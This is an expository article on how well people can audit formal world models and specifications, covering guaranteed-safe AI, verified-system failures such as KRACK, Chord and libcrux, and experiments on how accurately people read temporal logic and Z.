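# Human Auditability and Readability of Formal World Models and Specifications

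## What a formal model is and what an audit must find

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. Engineers apply it to computer programs, microchips and railway signalling, and lately to software written by AI. Each proof relies on a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and a mathematical statement of what counts as correct or safe, and it holds only as far as those two texts are right. Human auditability is how well people can find the errors in them. The people who matter most are domain experts, such as signalling engineers or physicians, who know what the texts describe but may never have learned to read logic.

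### The parts of a proof, and where trust goes

A *world model* is a mathematical description of how a system's environment behaves and responds to the system's actions. A *specification* is a formal statement of the behaviour that designers require or forbid, written in terms of the world model or the program. A *verifier* is a program that checks whether a system satisfies a specification relative to a model.

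A railway level crossing illustrates the world model, the specification and the verifier. When a sensor up the line detects an approaching train, a controller closes a barrier across the road. The world model states that a train reaches the crossing at least 30 seconds after it passes the sensor, and that the barrier needs 25 seconds to close. The specification requires the barrier to be down whenever a train is on the crossing. The verifier works only from these two texts and the controller's program, without testing a real train. It searches for a sequence of events that breaks the rule and reports success if none exists.

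With a proof, people don't have to check the program line by line, and often they don't have to read the proof either. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof, so people need to understand only that checker. The same checker is used on a great many proofs, so there are many chances to find its bugs. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an essay in the programming newsletter Computer Things, rates a faulty prover as far rarer than any other cause of failure in verified code. The world model and the specification haven't been tested through this kind of reuse, because people usually have to write them from scratch for each system.

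AI has made this imbalance larger. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work of a kind that used to take experts years. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one person directed a group of AI agents from application code down to a processor design in five weeks. No human reviewed the proofs themselves. People checked only whether each proof had passed the checker and whether its statement was the intended one. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) explains that nobody needs to trust the AI for the proofs, because a checker rejects the bad ones and a wrong guess wastes only time. However, no checker can catch a mistake in the specification.

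Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, draws the general conclusion that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools to help people audit them.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) measured how much text a human has to judge in one case, the ten mathematical results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with proofs in the formal language Lean. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements that a human has to judge to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. This ratio is somewhat optimistic for safety proofs, because the results were in mathematics and theoretical computer science and had no physical environment to describe. A proof about a power grid also needs a model of the grid, which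 may well be longer than the specification.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* checks one formal text against another, for instance a program against its specification. *Validation* checks whether a model or specification matches the world and the intent. *Validation Obligations* (Mashkoor, Leuschel and Egyed, 2021) describes verification as checking that we build the software right, and validation as checking that we build the right software. An *audit* is validation by people who read, question or run the formal text. Its purpose is to find *modelling errors*, mismatches between the text and the world or intent it should express.

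*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of AI agents writing security software in a language with built-in proof tools, describes a routine that was proved free of run-time errors but was still incorrect. The routine, part of the cryptographic scheme FrodoKEM, packed a message at a fixed two bits per coefficient, which is correct for the scheme's smallest setting but wrong for the larger ones. It passed its tests at the smallest setting, and only tests with known answers for the larger settings exposed the fault. To remedy it, a person had to compare the specification with the published standard.

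Mashkoor and colleagues stress that validation always includes an informal judgement. Engineers can compare the predictions of a few numerical models with measurements, but a system that does not exist yet cannot be measured, so its model must be compared with what future users want. Kallel and El Louadi adapt James Fetzer's 1988 argument about programs and physical machines to explain why no tool can take over this comparison entirely. A mechanical check needs both sides in formal notation. To check a formal statement against an informal question, somebody must first formalize the question, and that formalization may also be wrong. Checking it mechanically would require yet another formalization, so the process can end only when somebody judges that a formal text has a particular informal meaning.

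The argument is sound, but software can still make the judgement easier by working out a surprising consequence of a model and showing it to an engineer. The argument also establishes only that the last step is a judgement rather than a derivation. The claim that a human must make that judgement needs separate reasons. Some critics go further than this argument and doubt that anyone can show that a model fits the world at all.

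### The audit in guaranteed-safe AI

Human audit has an explicit place in *guaranteed-safe AI*. Dalrymple and colleagues define this as a family of approaches that aim to build AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier produces from a world model and a safety specification. They rank the ways of building each component by how much safety each way would give if it worked.

The scale for world models runs from Level 0, where developers have no model, to Level 5, where they need none because the specification covers every possible world. At Level 2, a machine learns the model, and developers check that it gives enough credence to existing human-made models. Level 3 models may also come from machine learning, but they are "fully audited by human domain experts". Level 4 replaces the expert audit with a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.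 The scale for specifications runs from Level 0 to Level 7. At Level 5, the parts are "all human audited, but synthesised by AI", and at Level 6, people write comprehensive specifications by hand.

So at both levels that mention an audit, a machine may write the text and people must find what is wrong with it. The levels do not specify what share of the errors the experts should catch or what they must be able to do with the text. Dalrymple and colleagues count it as a benefit of their approach that regulators and the public could challenge a developer's assumptions, as regulators do in other safety-critical industries. This is possible only if people can find the assumptions and see what follows from them.

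A calculation in the same paper shows how quickly errors in the model weaken a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps. A property that the verifier has proved for those steps should then hold in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and *n* is a thousand, this bound is about 37 per cent. The value of ε has to come from outside the proof. Modelling errors can also be systematic. If a railway buys trains that are faster than the model allows, the model is wrong every time one of them passes.

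### The level crossing and its four errors

Crossings of this kind have been a test case for formal methods since the 1980s. *A Benchmark for Comparing Different Approaches for Specifying and Verifying Real-Time Systems* (Heitmeyer, Labaw and Jeffords, 1993) generalized an example by Nancy Leveson to several tracks and any number of trains. Daskaya, Huhn and Milius (2011) tried to verify two crossing controllers from a rail manufacturer and ran into severe complexity problems, even though the controllers were only moderate in size. The crossing described above is much simpler, with one track, one sensor and one barrier.

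In symbols, its safety property is

G(train → down)

Here *train* means "a train is on the crossing" and *down* means "the barrier is fully closed". Each is either true or false at any given moment. The arrow means "if … then", so train → down is false only when a train is on the crossing and the barrier is not fully closed. When no train is on the crossing, it is true whatever the barrier's position. G means "always", so the whole formula requires train → down to be true at every moment. Another symbol, F, means "now or at some later time". G and F belong to *temporal logic*, a logic for statements about time. They express the order of moments but not the number of seconds between them, so the 30 and the 25 seconds appear in the world model and not in the formula.

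We introduce four errors into this example, one at a time, leaving the rest of the text correct. The verifier still reports success in each case.

The *no-train error* is a mistaken condition in the world model. The model correctly lets a train enter the crossing only after the sensor has reported it, but wrongly lets the sensor report a train only once it is on the crossing. Each event requires the other to happen first, so no train ever enters the crossing. Since *train* is never true, the if-then statement holds at every moment, and the property passes even for a barrier welded open. This error represents models that leave out real-world behaviour. It also produces a *vacuous pass*, a successful check in which part of the specification (here *down*) made no difference to the result.

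In the *late-barrier error*, the model is right but the formula is wrong. The author has written G(train → F down), which can be read as "whenever there is a train, the barrier comes down." But a barrier that closes a minute after the train has entered also satisfies the formula. The error is harmless as long as the barrier closes in 25 seconds. It becomes dangerous if someone fits a slower motor, because the design will still pass verification. Heitmeyer and colleagues stress that a real-time system must perform certain functions within specified intervals, which they call bounded liveness, and F by itself sets no bound. The late-barrier error is an example of *misformalization*, where a formal statement differs in meaning from the informal one behind it. A formal statement that keeps the meaning of its source is *faithful*.

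A specification can be inadequate even when every line in it is correct. The *missing-requirement error*, which stands for incomplete specifications in general, is that nothing requires the barrier ever to rise. A controller that lowers the barrier at the start and never raises it satisfies G(train → down), but the road stays closed. Heitmeyer and colleagues added a rule to their benchmark to exclude this solution. Their safety property requires g(t) = 0 whenever a train is in the crossing, where g(t) is the angle of the gate at time t, with 0 for down and 90 for up. The added rule, which they call the "utility property", requires g(t) = 90 at all other times, except for one fixed margin before a train enters an empty crossing and another after the crossing has emptied.

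The last error is the *false-timing error*. The 30-second minimum was true of the trains that ran when the engineers wrote the model, but new trains cover the distance in 20 seconds. The barrier still needs 25, so a train reaches the crossing five seconds before the barrier finishes closing. The formula is faithful, the model is consistent and the proof is correct, but an assumption about the world is no longer true. Computer Things calls wrong assumptions arguably the most important and most subtle source of bugs in verified code, and notes that many can become false long after the code is in use.

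### Three senses of "readable"

People who call a specification readable may mean that a reader can parse it, explaining each symbol and how the parts fit together. They may instead mean that a reader can predict what it implies, such as whether it permits a given sequence of events, or that a reader will notice errors and omissions without being told where to look.

The crossing example shows that a reader can have one of these abilities without the others. Anyone who has learned the notation can parse "F down". It is harder to work out whether the formula permits a barrier that closes a minute late, and harder still to think of asking. The two conditions behind the no-train error are easy to understand one by one, but the error appears only when a reader combines them. The false timing is easy to read, and its consequence is simple arithmetic, since 25 is less than 30, but recognising that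 it is false takes knowledge of the trains. A logician with perfect command of the notation would miss it, while a signalling engineer who knows the new trains might notice it, if they read as far as that line.

A missing requirement has no symbols to parse. To notice it, a reader has to bring a list of what a crossing is for or hit on an unwelcome consequence of the specification, such as that the barrier may stay down for good. Mashkoor and colleagues likewise describe validation as comparing what follows from the specification with what people observe or expect. Readers therefore often notice an omission by predicting what the specification allows, but only if they happen to draw the right consequence. A change of notation may also help with one ability and not another. Writing "implies" in place of the arrow makes the formula easier to parse but doesn't help a reader notice that the barrier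 never has to rise.

The same gap appears among professional mathematicians. One of OpenAI's ten results, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes, was still in dispute four weeks after publication. Its formal statement is 223 lines long, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's work for the right reader. But those lines include 22 new definitions, used in place of ones the community has already vetted. They estimate that a specialist in the field who also reads Lean fluently would need days to judge whether these definitions together express what Connes conjectured, and there are very few such people.

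## Modelling errors that survived formal verification

Investigators have traced some failures of verified systems to a wrong model or specification, and others to unverified code or the verification tools. Popular accounts often group these failures together, but an expert who audits the model or specification can find only the first kind of error.

### Errors in the specification and errors outside it

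In 2022, researchers proved that the code of a prototype of the firmware behind Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture agrees with its specification. The architecture is a set of processor features that shield one program's memory from the rest of the machine. *The first formal verification of a prototype of Arm CCA firmware* (Help Net Security, 2022) made a broader claim, that formal verification proves software and hardware "absolutely correct".

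Computer Things distinguishes three ways in which verified code can still be wrong. The proof may be invalid, the proved property may be the wrong one, or an assumption may be false. Its example of the second is leftpad, a small function that adds characters to the left of a text until the text reaches a given width. Several people have published machine-checked proofs that the result has length max(*n*, *len*), where *n* is the requested width and *len* is the length of the original text. But users want the result to fill *n* places on the screen. A Hebrew letter with several marks takes up one place but counts as several characters, so the verified Lean version pads it with too few hyphens. As in the late-barrier error, the formula is close to what was intended but does not match it.

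*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) counted such faults in three larger programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each program keeps data consistent across several computers and came with a machine-checked proof. Reading and testing the code revealed 16 bugs. Eleven were in the "shim", the unverified code that connects the verified core to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None were in the verified protocols.

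One of the three specification bugs was a missing requirement in IronFleet. One of its services should carry out each request exactly once, even if a client resends it. The top-level specification omitted this requirement, so the verifier would have accepted an implementation that carried out a resent request twice.

The eleven shim bugs are harder to classify. Fonseca and colleagues traced them to assumptions in the verified core that did not hold. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the shim sent messages by a method that allows duplicates. One can call this a bug in the shim, which should have removed the duplicates, or a modelling error, because the model left out duplicates that the real network can deliver. Computer Things acknowledges that its categories overlap in the same way. Under either label, the assumption was written in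 the formal text, where a network engineer auditing it could have recognised it as false. In that respect it resembles the false-timing error.

A case from April 2026 involves lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote in Lean and proved correct. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The experimenter deleted all the theorems and documentation so that Claude, an AI model, would not know the code was verified, then set Claude to attack it. Claude ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that feed a system huge numbers of malformed inputs, for about 19 hours. In nearly 106 million runs, they found no memory errors in the verified code. They did expose two faults, but both were outside that code, so the post's title can mislead.

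The first fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every compiled Lean program. When a program allocates a block of memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If the requested size is close to 2⁶⁴ bytes, the sum overflows to a small number, and the program writes a large amount of data into a block of about 23 bytes. The second fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. It used the size given in a file's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a header giving a size of several exabytes could crash the program.

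The post calls the second fault "a missing specification", but this omission differs from the one in IronFleet. The archive reader had no theorems, so nobody had made a false or incomplete claim about it. An auditor could have found the gap by listing the modules and looking for theorems about each.

The main theorem itself takes more careful reading. For any data under one gigabyte, it states that

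decompress(compress(data)) = data

The theorem covers only input that the library has compressed itself, whereas an attacker sends files made in other ways. Taken alone, it would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, because it doesn't require the output to be smaller or in the standard format. The library's other proofs cover more of the compression process, but someone who saw only this formula could easily think it proves more than it does.

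Proof checkers can also fail. In July 2026, someone published a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that exploited a bug in the core of Lean. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the forged disproof also passed an independently written checker.

### Behaviour that the models left out

The Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 had a published correctness proof for twelve years before anyone found an attack that the proof did not rule out. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point in a handshake that produces a fresh encryption key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (Changhua He et al., 2005) proved that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity.

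Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the protocol in 2017 without contradicting either result. Their paper, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, describes the attack, now known as KRACK. When the laptop receives the third message, it sends the fourth to confirm and then installs the key. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point sends the third again. Many devices responded by installing the same key a second time, which reset the counter that numbers their packets. An attacker could cause this by blocking the fourth message.

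The reset matters because WPA2 encrypts each packet with a stream of bits computed from the key and the packet's number. If the number repeats under the same key, so does the stream. Call two packets P₁ and P₂, and the repeated stream S. The attacker records

C₁ = P₁ ⊕ S and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ S

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Combining the two recordings cancels the stream and leaves C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂. Anyone who knows or can guess one packet can then read the other. The attacker never learns the key and never impersonates anyone, so both proved properties still hold.

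Vanhoef explained on the website about the attack that the formal models of WPA2 did not define when a device installs the key. The requirement "no device installs the same key twice" was missing, and nobody could have written it without first adding installation to the models' events. In the level crossing example, an engineer could add the missing rule that the barrier must rise without changing the model, because the model already contains a barrier that can rise. The WPA2 models left out real behaviour, as the model with the no-train error does, but their proofs were not vacuous.

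Vanhoef found the flaw by reading code. While finishing another paper, he was checking a claim about the operating system OpenBSD in code he had already read many times. He noticed the call that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. The formal model left out key installation, so a reader of the model would have had to think of that step unprompted. In 2020, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a more detailed model that included key installation and packet counters, and proved that the repaired protocol resists the attack.

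Chord, a method for finding data on a large network of computers without a central index, had even more readers. The computers form a ring, each keeping a pointer to the next, and they regularly repair the pointers as computers join or fail. When Ion Stoica and colleagues introduced Chord in 2001, they advertised its "provable correctness". The paper became one of the most cited in computer science, and a follow-up by some of the same researchers gave proofs about how the ring repairs itself.

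Pamela Zave described the Chord protocol in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches every case up to a chosen size for a counterexample. Her 2012 paper *Using Lightweight Modeling to Understand Chord* reports that no published version of the protocol was correct under the Chord papers' assumptions about failures. A version is correct if, once computers stop joining and failing, the ring eventually repairs itself so that every member can be reached. Zave also found that none of seven properties claimed as *invariants* was one. An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves.

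Chord's original proofs were written for human readers and no machine had checked them, so strictly speaking its errors did not survive formal verification. The case is still useful evidence about reading, because thousands of people studied the protocol and many implemented it. Like the no-train error, Chord's errors were hard to spot because the rules, here for joining, failing and repairing, each look sensible, but particular sequences of them cause problems. Zave later published a corrected version with a proof. It requires, among other things, that the ring start with a minimum number of members, a condition that the original version did not state.

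### Specifications that departed from their source

The errors in libcrux, a library developed by the company Cryspen, were in lines that anyone could read. The library implements ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. The standard, FIPS 203, defines the method in mathematical notation and pseudocode. Cryspen restated it in F\*, a language for programs and proofs, so that a prover could check the library's code against this version. In February 2026, *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, by the consultancy Symbolic Software, reported two errors in the F\* version.

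One was a wrong constant. To save space, ML-KEM squeezes numbers between 0 and 3,328 into *d* bits and later expands them again. The standard expands a value *y* by rounding 3329·*y* / 2ᵈ to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor and then rounding down:

⌊(3329·*y* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The F\* text added 1,664 for every *d*. The author had apparently carried this constant over from the function just above, where it is correct because that function divides by 3,329. For *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the specification therefore gave 832 instead of the standard's 0.

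Symbolic Software's account also contains an error. It states that the specification and the standard disagree on every input for all five values of *d* in question. For the largest, *d* = 11, the correct constant is 1,024, and the two formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero. The specification is still wrong, but a reviewer who tests only a few inputs at that setting could easily miss the error. The post's worked examples use *d* = 1, 4 and 10.

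The other error was a missing step in encryption. ML-KEM multiplies polynomials quickly by first converting them into another form, using a variant of the Fourier transform, and it must convert the product back before adding anything to it. The specification left out the conversion back in one formula, although a similar formula two lines earlier and the section on decryption both included it. The programmers got the step right in both the code and the English comment beside it.

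Both are misformalizations, but they differ from the late-barrier error. "F down" is weaker than the intended rule, so a correct controller passes and so do some bad ones. Correct code could not satisfy the ML-KEM formulas, so a prover that compared the code with the specification should have reported a failure. According to Symbolic Software, the prover never made the comparison, because the build settings made it accept the relevant modules without checking their proofs. The company found a false lemma in the same way, which claimed that values as large as 4,095 fit into a single bit. That error was in a proof rather than in the specification, and the project's status table listed the module as fully verified.

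The errors in the specification had been in a public repository since August 2024. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist and a specialist in verified cryptography, made them. His expertise in the notation evidently did not prevent him from wrongly copying a constant or omitting a step, and no other reader reported either mistake for eighteen months.

Cryspen's published reply deals with different bugs, which were in unverified code. Symbolic Software had criticised the company for them a week earlier in *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026). They included a missing check that the relevant internet standard requires and a message counter that could wrap round to zero and weaken the encryption. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, answered that verification covers only the verified modules, that bugs had repeatedly turned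 up in the unverified parts around them, and that users need to test and review those parts like any other software. He also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software published the specification errors in response to that statement.

Cryspen and Symbolic Software disagree less about unverified code than their tone suggests. Symbolic Software itself writes that formal verification is not designed to catch the kind of faults it reported in its first post. They disagree on whether Cryspen had made clear which code was verified. Bhargavan says that each part of the library documents what has been proved and that every change must pass verification again. Symbolic Software points to the status table and to build settings that skip the slow proofs by default, which is hard to reconcile with his description. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Cryspen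 sells verified software and Symbolic Software sells security audits. Anyone can check the two specification errors independently by comparing the formulas with FIPS 203.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) gives Symbolic Software's full list of thirteen faults in libcrux and a companion library. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. The fourth of these concerns ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (Symbolic Software, 2026) explains that the proofs for certain fast processor instructions relied on an incorrect description of those instructions. The prover took this description as given because the processor is part of the program's surroundings. Like the false-timing error, this was an error in the world model, but the description of the instructions had never been true.

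Arm, by contrast, wrote and verified the specification for its Confidential Compute Architecture while the specification and the verification were both still changing. The architecture's central component, the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), is a small piece of firmware that isolates protected programs, called realms, from each other and from the operating system. Much of the RMM specification consists of preconditions and postconditions, which state what must be true before a command and what the command must bring about. *Verifying components of Arm(R) Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) gives the example of a command that takes the address of a block of memory. If the block is not yet assigned to the protected area and lies in ordinary memory, the command moves it into the protected area and marks it as delegated.

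This document is a PDF, so Arm's engineers could not give it to a prover directly. In slides about the work, Vafeiadi Bila (2024) explains that the team translated it into the language of the prover HOL4, validated the translation and proved an invariant about it. But the document kept changing. Arm's *Realm Management Monitor specification* (2024) opens with a list of corrections made in July of that year, one of which adds a success condition to a command that reads an entry from a memory table.

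Arm lists this as a clarification rather than a defect, and the omission may have misled nobody, but it shows what an invariant can miss. A typical invariant of such a system would be that no block of memory ever belongs to two realms. A command that only reads a table cannot break that rule, whatever value it returns, so the invariant can be proved with or without the missing condition. Similarly, in the level crossing, G(train → down) can hold whether or not the barrier ever rises.

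Other parts of the specification may never have reached the prover. According to slides by Arm (2023), the conditions for commands are mostly formal, but rules in prose, diagrams and tables describe the rest, including interrupts and how a realm proves its identity. Vafeiadi Bila also notes that many chip makers were already building for the draft version 1.1 when the published version was 1.0. Proofs about one version do not cover the next unless someone reruns them. Researchers who applied a second verification tool, ESBMC, to the RMM found a bug that Arm confirmed and fixed, but it was in the code, not the specification.

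### How the errors came to light

People found most of these errors by comparing the formal text, or the system, with something the original proof had not used. Zave built a second model of Chord. Symbolic Software checked libcrux's specification against the published standard. Vanhoef compared the Wi-Fi handshake with code that implemented it, and what he noticed led to the attack. Accidents have also exposed errors. In 1993 an airliner overran the runway at Warsaw although its braking logic worked as specified.

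Testing code can miss errors in its specification. Tests exposed the FrodoKEM error because the code had the same mistake as its specification. In libcrux only the specification was wrong, so no test of the code could have revealed the error. Fuzzing has a similar limit, because it mainly detects crashes and memory errors, and a program can do the wrong thing without causing either. Someone has to test the specification itself, for instance by checking its output for an input of zero.

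These cases probably can't show what share of bugs come from wrong specifications. Three of the 16 bugs reported by Fonseca and colleagues were in specifications, and four of Kobeissi's 13 were in specifications or proofs, which together make about a quarter of the total. The same caution applies to a seemingly more reassuring figure from Bhargavan, who reports that the developers of HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified F\* code, found errors in its specifications twice in nine years of use.

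But these counts include only errors that somebody found, and some kinds are much easier to find than others. When a specification is too strict or differs from the code, verification fails, and developers who run the check investigate. A specification that is too weak passes verification, so nobody has a reason to look again. Crashes produce bug reports, whereas a missing requirement may go unnoticed until an attack or accident exposes it. The counts therefore probably understate the share of errors that are omissions.

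The choice of systems is also skewed, because all of these specifications or protocols were public and most of the systems were well known. Researchers can build a reputation by breaking WPA2, and Symbolic Software examined libcrux's specification during a public quarrel. Few outsiders see the models that companies use internally, and perhaps nobody reads them with the same determination to find a mistake. If no errors have been reported in such a model, it may be sound, or no one may have looked.

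The cases also don't show how often readers succeed. When a reviewer catches a wrong formula before release, there is usually no public record of the correction, so the published cases are almost all failures. Collections of formalized mathematics allow somewhat better counts, because reviewers can go through every statement. But to measure how well people read formal text, an experimenter has to know the right answers beforehand and give the same text to many readers.

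## How accurately people read logical specifications

Since the 1990s, researchers have run experiments on how accurately people read logical specifications. Readers' scores range from almost perfect to below half, and much of the variation comes from the task. Readers did best when drawing one simple conclusion from a rule, and worst when deciding whether a specification guaranteed a stated goal, which is the task closest to an audit.

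### Explaining a formula in English

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) grew out of a research talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard logic built on G and F. Two of the researchers behind the study were there and saw that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience had noticed. The study tested students from an applied logic course and researchers who already knew LTL. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Besides G and F, the formulas used two more operators. X means "at the next moment", and *x* U *y*, read "*x* until *y*", requires *y* to become true at some point and *x* to hold at every moment before that.

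In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later asked other students and people at a research symposium similar questions about a version of LTL for finite sequences. The table shows the share of wrong answers. The question sets differed, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Readers | Formula into English | English into formula |
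|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 24 embedded-systems students, 2022 | 39% | 63% |
| 24 symposium respondents, 2023 | 20% | 34% |

Every group made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them. This favors auditors, who mostly read, but it also means that the formulas they receive contain many errors. In the later study, for example, 14 people asked to write "red is on exactly once" produced a formula that also allowed red to come on earlier.

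The reading scores may also overstate how well people understood the formulas. Someone who translates "red U green" as "red is on until green is on" has only replaced the symbol with its name. Greenman and colleagues added the questions about sequences partly because such answers don't show what the reader thinks "until" means.

Students often misread "until" in linear temporal logic (LTL). *Eventually, Understanding*, a set of slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), uses the rule "no cookie until the homework is done". In LTL, this rule requires the homework to get done eventually. About half of the 2021 students and most of the 2022 students made a mistake that, applied to this rule, would let a child comply by never doing the homework and never having a cookie. A smaller number thought that the first condition must stop when the second begins, which would mean the child has to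 take a cookie the moment the homework is finished. Students in both years made these mistakes even though they saw the operators written as English words rather than letters.

Readers also added an "always" that was not in the formula. Without G at the front, an LTL formula applies only to the first moment. If the level-crossing specification were train → down instead of G(train → down), the rule would apply only to a train that was on the crossing at the first moment. Four researchers and four of the 11 students in the last round made this kind of mistake with a formula meaning "if red is on now, it is on three steps from now".

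One question in the finite-trace study resembles the no-train error. The formula was

G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red))

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Whenever red is on, it must be off at the next step and on again at the step after that. This looks like a description of a blinking light. But each red light requires another one two steps later, and in a sequence that ends, the last red light has no successor. The formula therefore forbids red altogether. Seven answers described the blinking light and added that the sequence must have at least three states. One came from the symposium, where many of the respondents were specialists in this logic.

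### Drawing conclusions from a specification

Older experiments used Z, a specification language based on set theory that divides a text into boxes called schemas. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot tested whether trained readers make the same reasoning errors in Z that psychologists have found in everyday language. Their four experiments involved 120 people, who had used Z for 4.6 years on average.

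In one question, a specification for a nuclear reactor stated that if the cooler is above its maximum temperature, the reactor's status is not "Ok". Participants learned that the status was not "Ok" and had to choose what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because the status can be bad for another reason. On questions of this form, up to 45 per cent of participants drew a conclusion anyway.

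The 40 people in the experiment on if-then rules did well overall. They gave correct answers 98 per cent of the time when they only had to apply a rule forwards, from a true condition to its result, and 73 per cent of the time on the hardest kind of question. The paper's list of scores gives the 73 per cent figure for a different fallacy from the one in the reactor question. However, its discussion and statistical model both show the reactor type as the hardest, so two labels in the list are probably swapped.

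The form of a rule made a large difference to how accurately people read it. Suppose a specification states that if a missile is off target, the report is "Miss". A reader who knows that the report is "Hit" has to reason backwards to conclude that the missile is on target. With single letters in place of meaningful names, the model by Vinter and colleagues predicts that a novice will succeed 60 per cent of the time and an expert 90 per cent. Turning the rule round, so that "Hit" implies "on target", keeps its meaning and raises the novice's predicted figure to 93 per cent. These are rough estimates, since the model accounts for only 18 per cent of the variation in the answers.

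Vinter and colleagues also found that people tended to make the same mistakes. In their pilot study, every participant mistranslated one piece of Z in the same way. Shared mistakes make it less useful to have several people audit a specification. If three reviewers each have an even chance of catching an error and they fail independently, at least one will catch it seven times out of eight. If they all misread the specification in the same way, the second and third reviewers add little.

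Scores were much lower on a longer text. In *The effects of structure on the comprehensibility of formal specifications*, Finney, Fedorec and Fenton (1997) gave 65 computing students a specification of a company telephone directory. The students had just finished about 40 hours of tuition in Z, and they had an hour to answer 20 questions. Some questions asked them to find or explain a line, others to add a feature. One group read a version with a single schema of 110 lines, another read one with six main schemas of about 20 lines each, and the third read one with 18 small schemas. The groups averaged 20.5, 26.7 and 27.5 marks out of 60, respectively. Breaking up the long schema helped, but dividing it further made no significant difference.

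These low marks do not show that program code would have been easier to read. *Experimental comparison of the comprehensibility of a Z specification and its implementation* (Snook and Harrison, 2004) tested this by comparing a Z specification with a Java version of the same system.

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, came closer to testing whether readers notice omissions. They gave 25 students near the end of a Z course multiple-choice questions without time pressure. The students correctly answered 89 per cent of the questions about symbols and 79 per cent of those about if-then rules, but only 66 per cent when one rule contained another. They scored 63 per cent on incomplete operations, whose specifications leave some situation or some part of the result undefined. In one example, the precondition for adding an item did not cover every case, and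 many students answered incorrectly. They had to work out what the specification left undefined, as a reader would have to do to discover that nothing makes the crossing barrier rise.

### Deciding whether a specification is good enough

In the studies so far, readers explained a formula or answered a specific question about it, but an auditor has to decide whether the whole specification achieves its purpose. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested people's ability to do this with *signal temporal logic* (STL), which engineers use for robots and other physical systems.

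STL adds quantities and deadlines to temporal logic. Its basic statements compare a measured value with a threshold, for example "the barrier's angle is below one degree", and its operators carry time windows. F[0,25] means "at some moment in the next 25 seconds", and G[0,25] means "at every moment in the next 25 seconds". In STL, the level-crossing specification could include the rule

G(sensor → F[0,25] (angle < 1))

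Whenever the sensor reports a train, the barrier must close within 25 seconds. A barrier that closes a minute late breaks this rule but satisfies the formula that contains the late-barrier error.

The 62 participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. A blue player wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while keeping away from red players, who do not move. Each question showed the starting positions and an STL specification that limited how blue could move. Participants decided whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. They could call the specification valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because it allowed blue to lose.

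Here is an invented question in the same style:

F[0,20] (blue is at the flag) ∧ G[0,40] (distance to red > 1)

This specification is invalid because Blue can obey the rule and still lose. The rule does not require Blue to go home, so Blue can stop at the flag and stay there. It is also easy to picture a winning plan that obeys the rule, in which Blue walks to the flag, avoids red and carries the flag home. The real specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols.

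Participants learned the rules and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 specifications drawn from a set of 60. On average, they got 13.6 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33 per cent. However, half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would score about 50 per cent, slightly better than the average participant.

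This comparison is a little unfair to the participants. Someone who rejected a bad specification for the wrong reason got no credit, although the rejection would still have stopped it in an audit. The average would have been higher if Siu and colleagues had scored only the decision to accept or reject. But someone who always answers "valid" catches no errors, so looking at the good and bad specifications separately is more useful.

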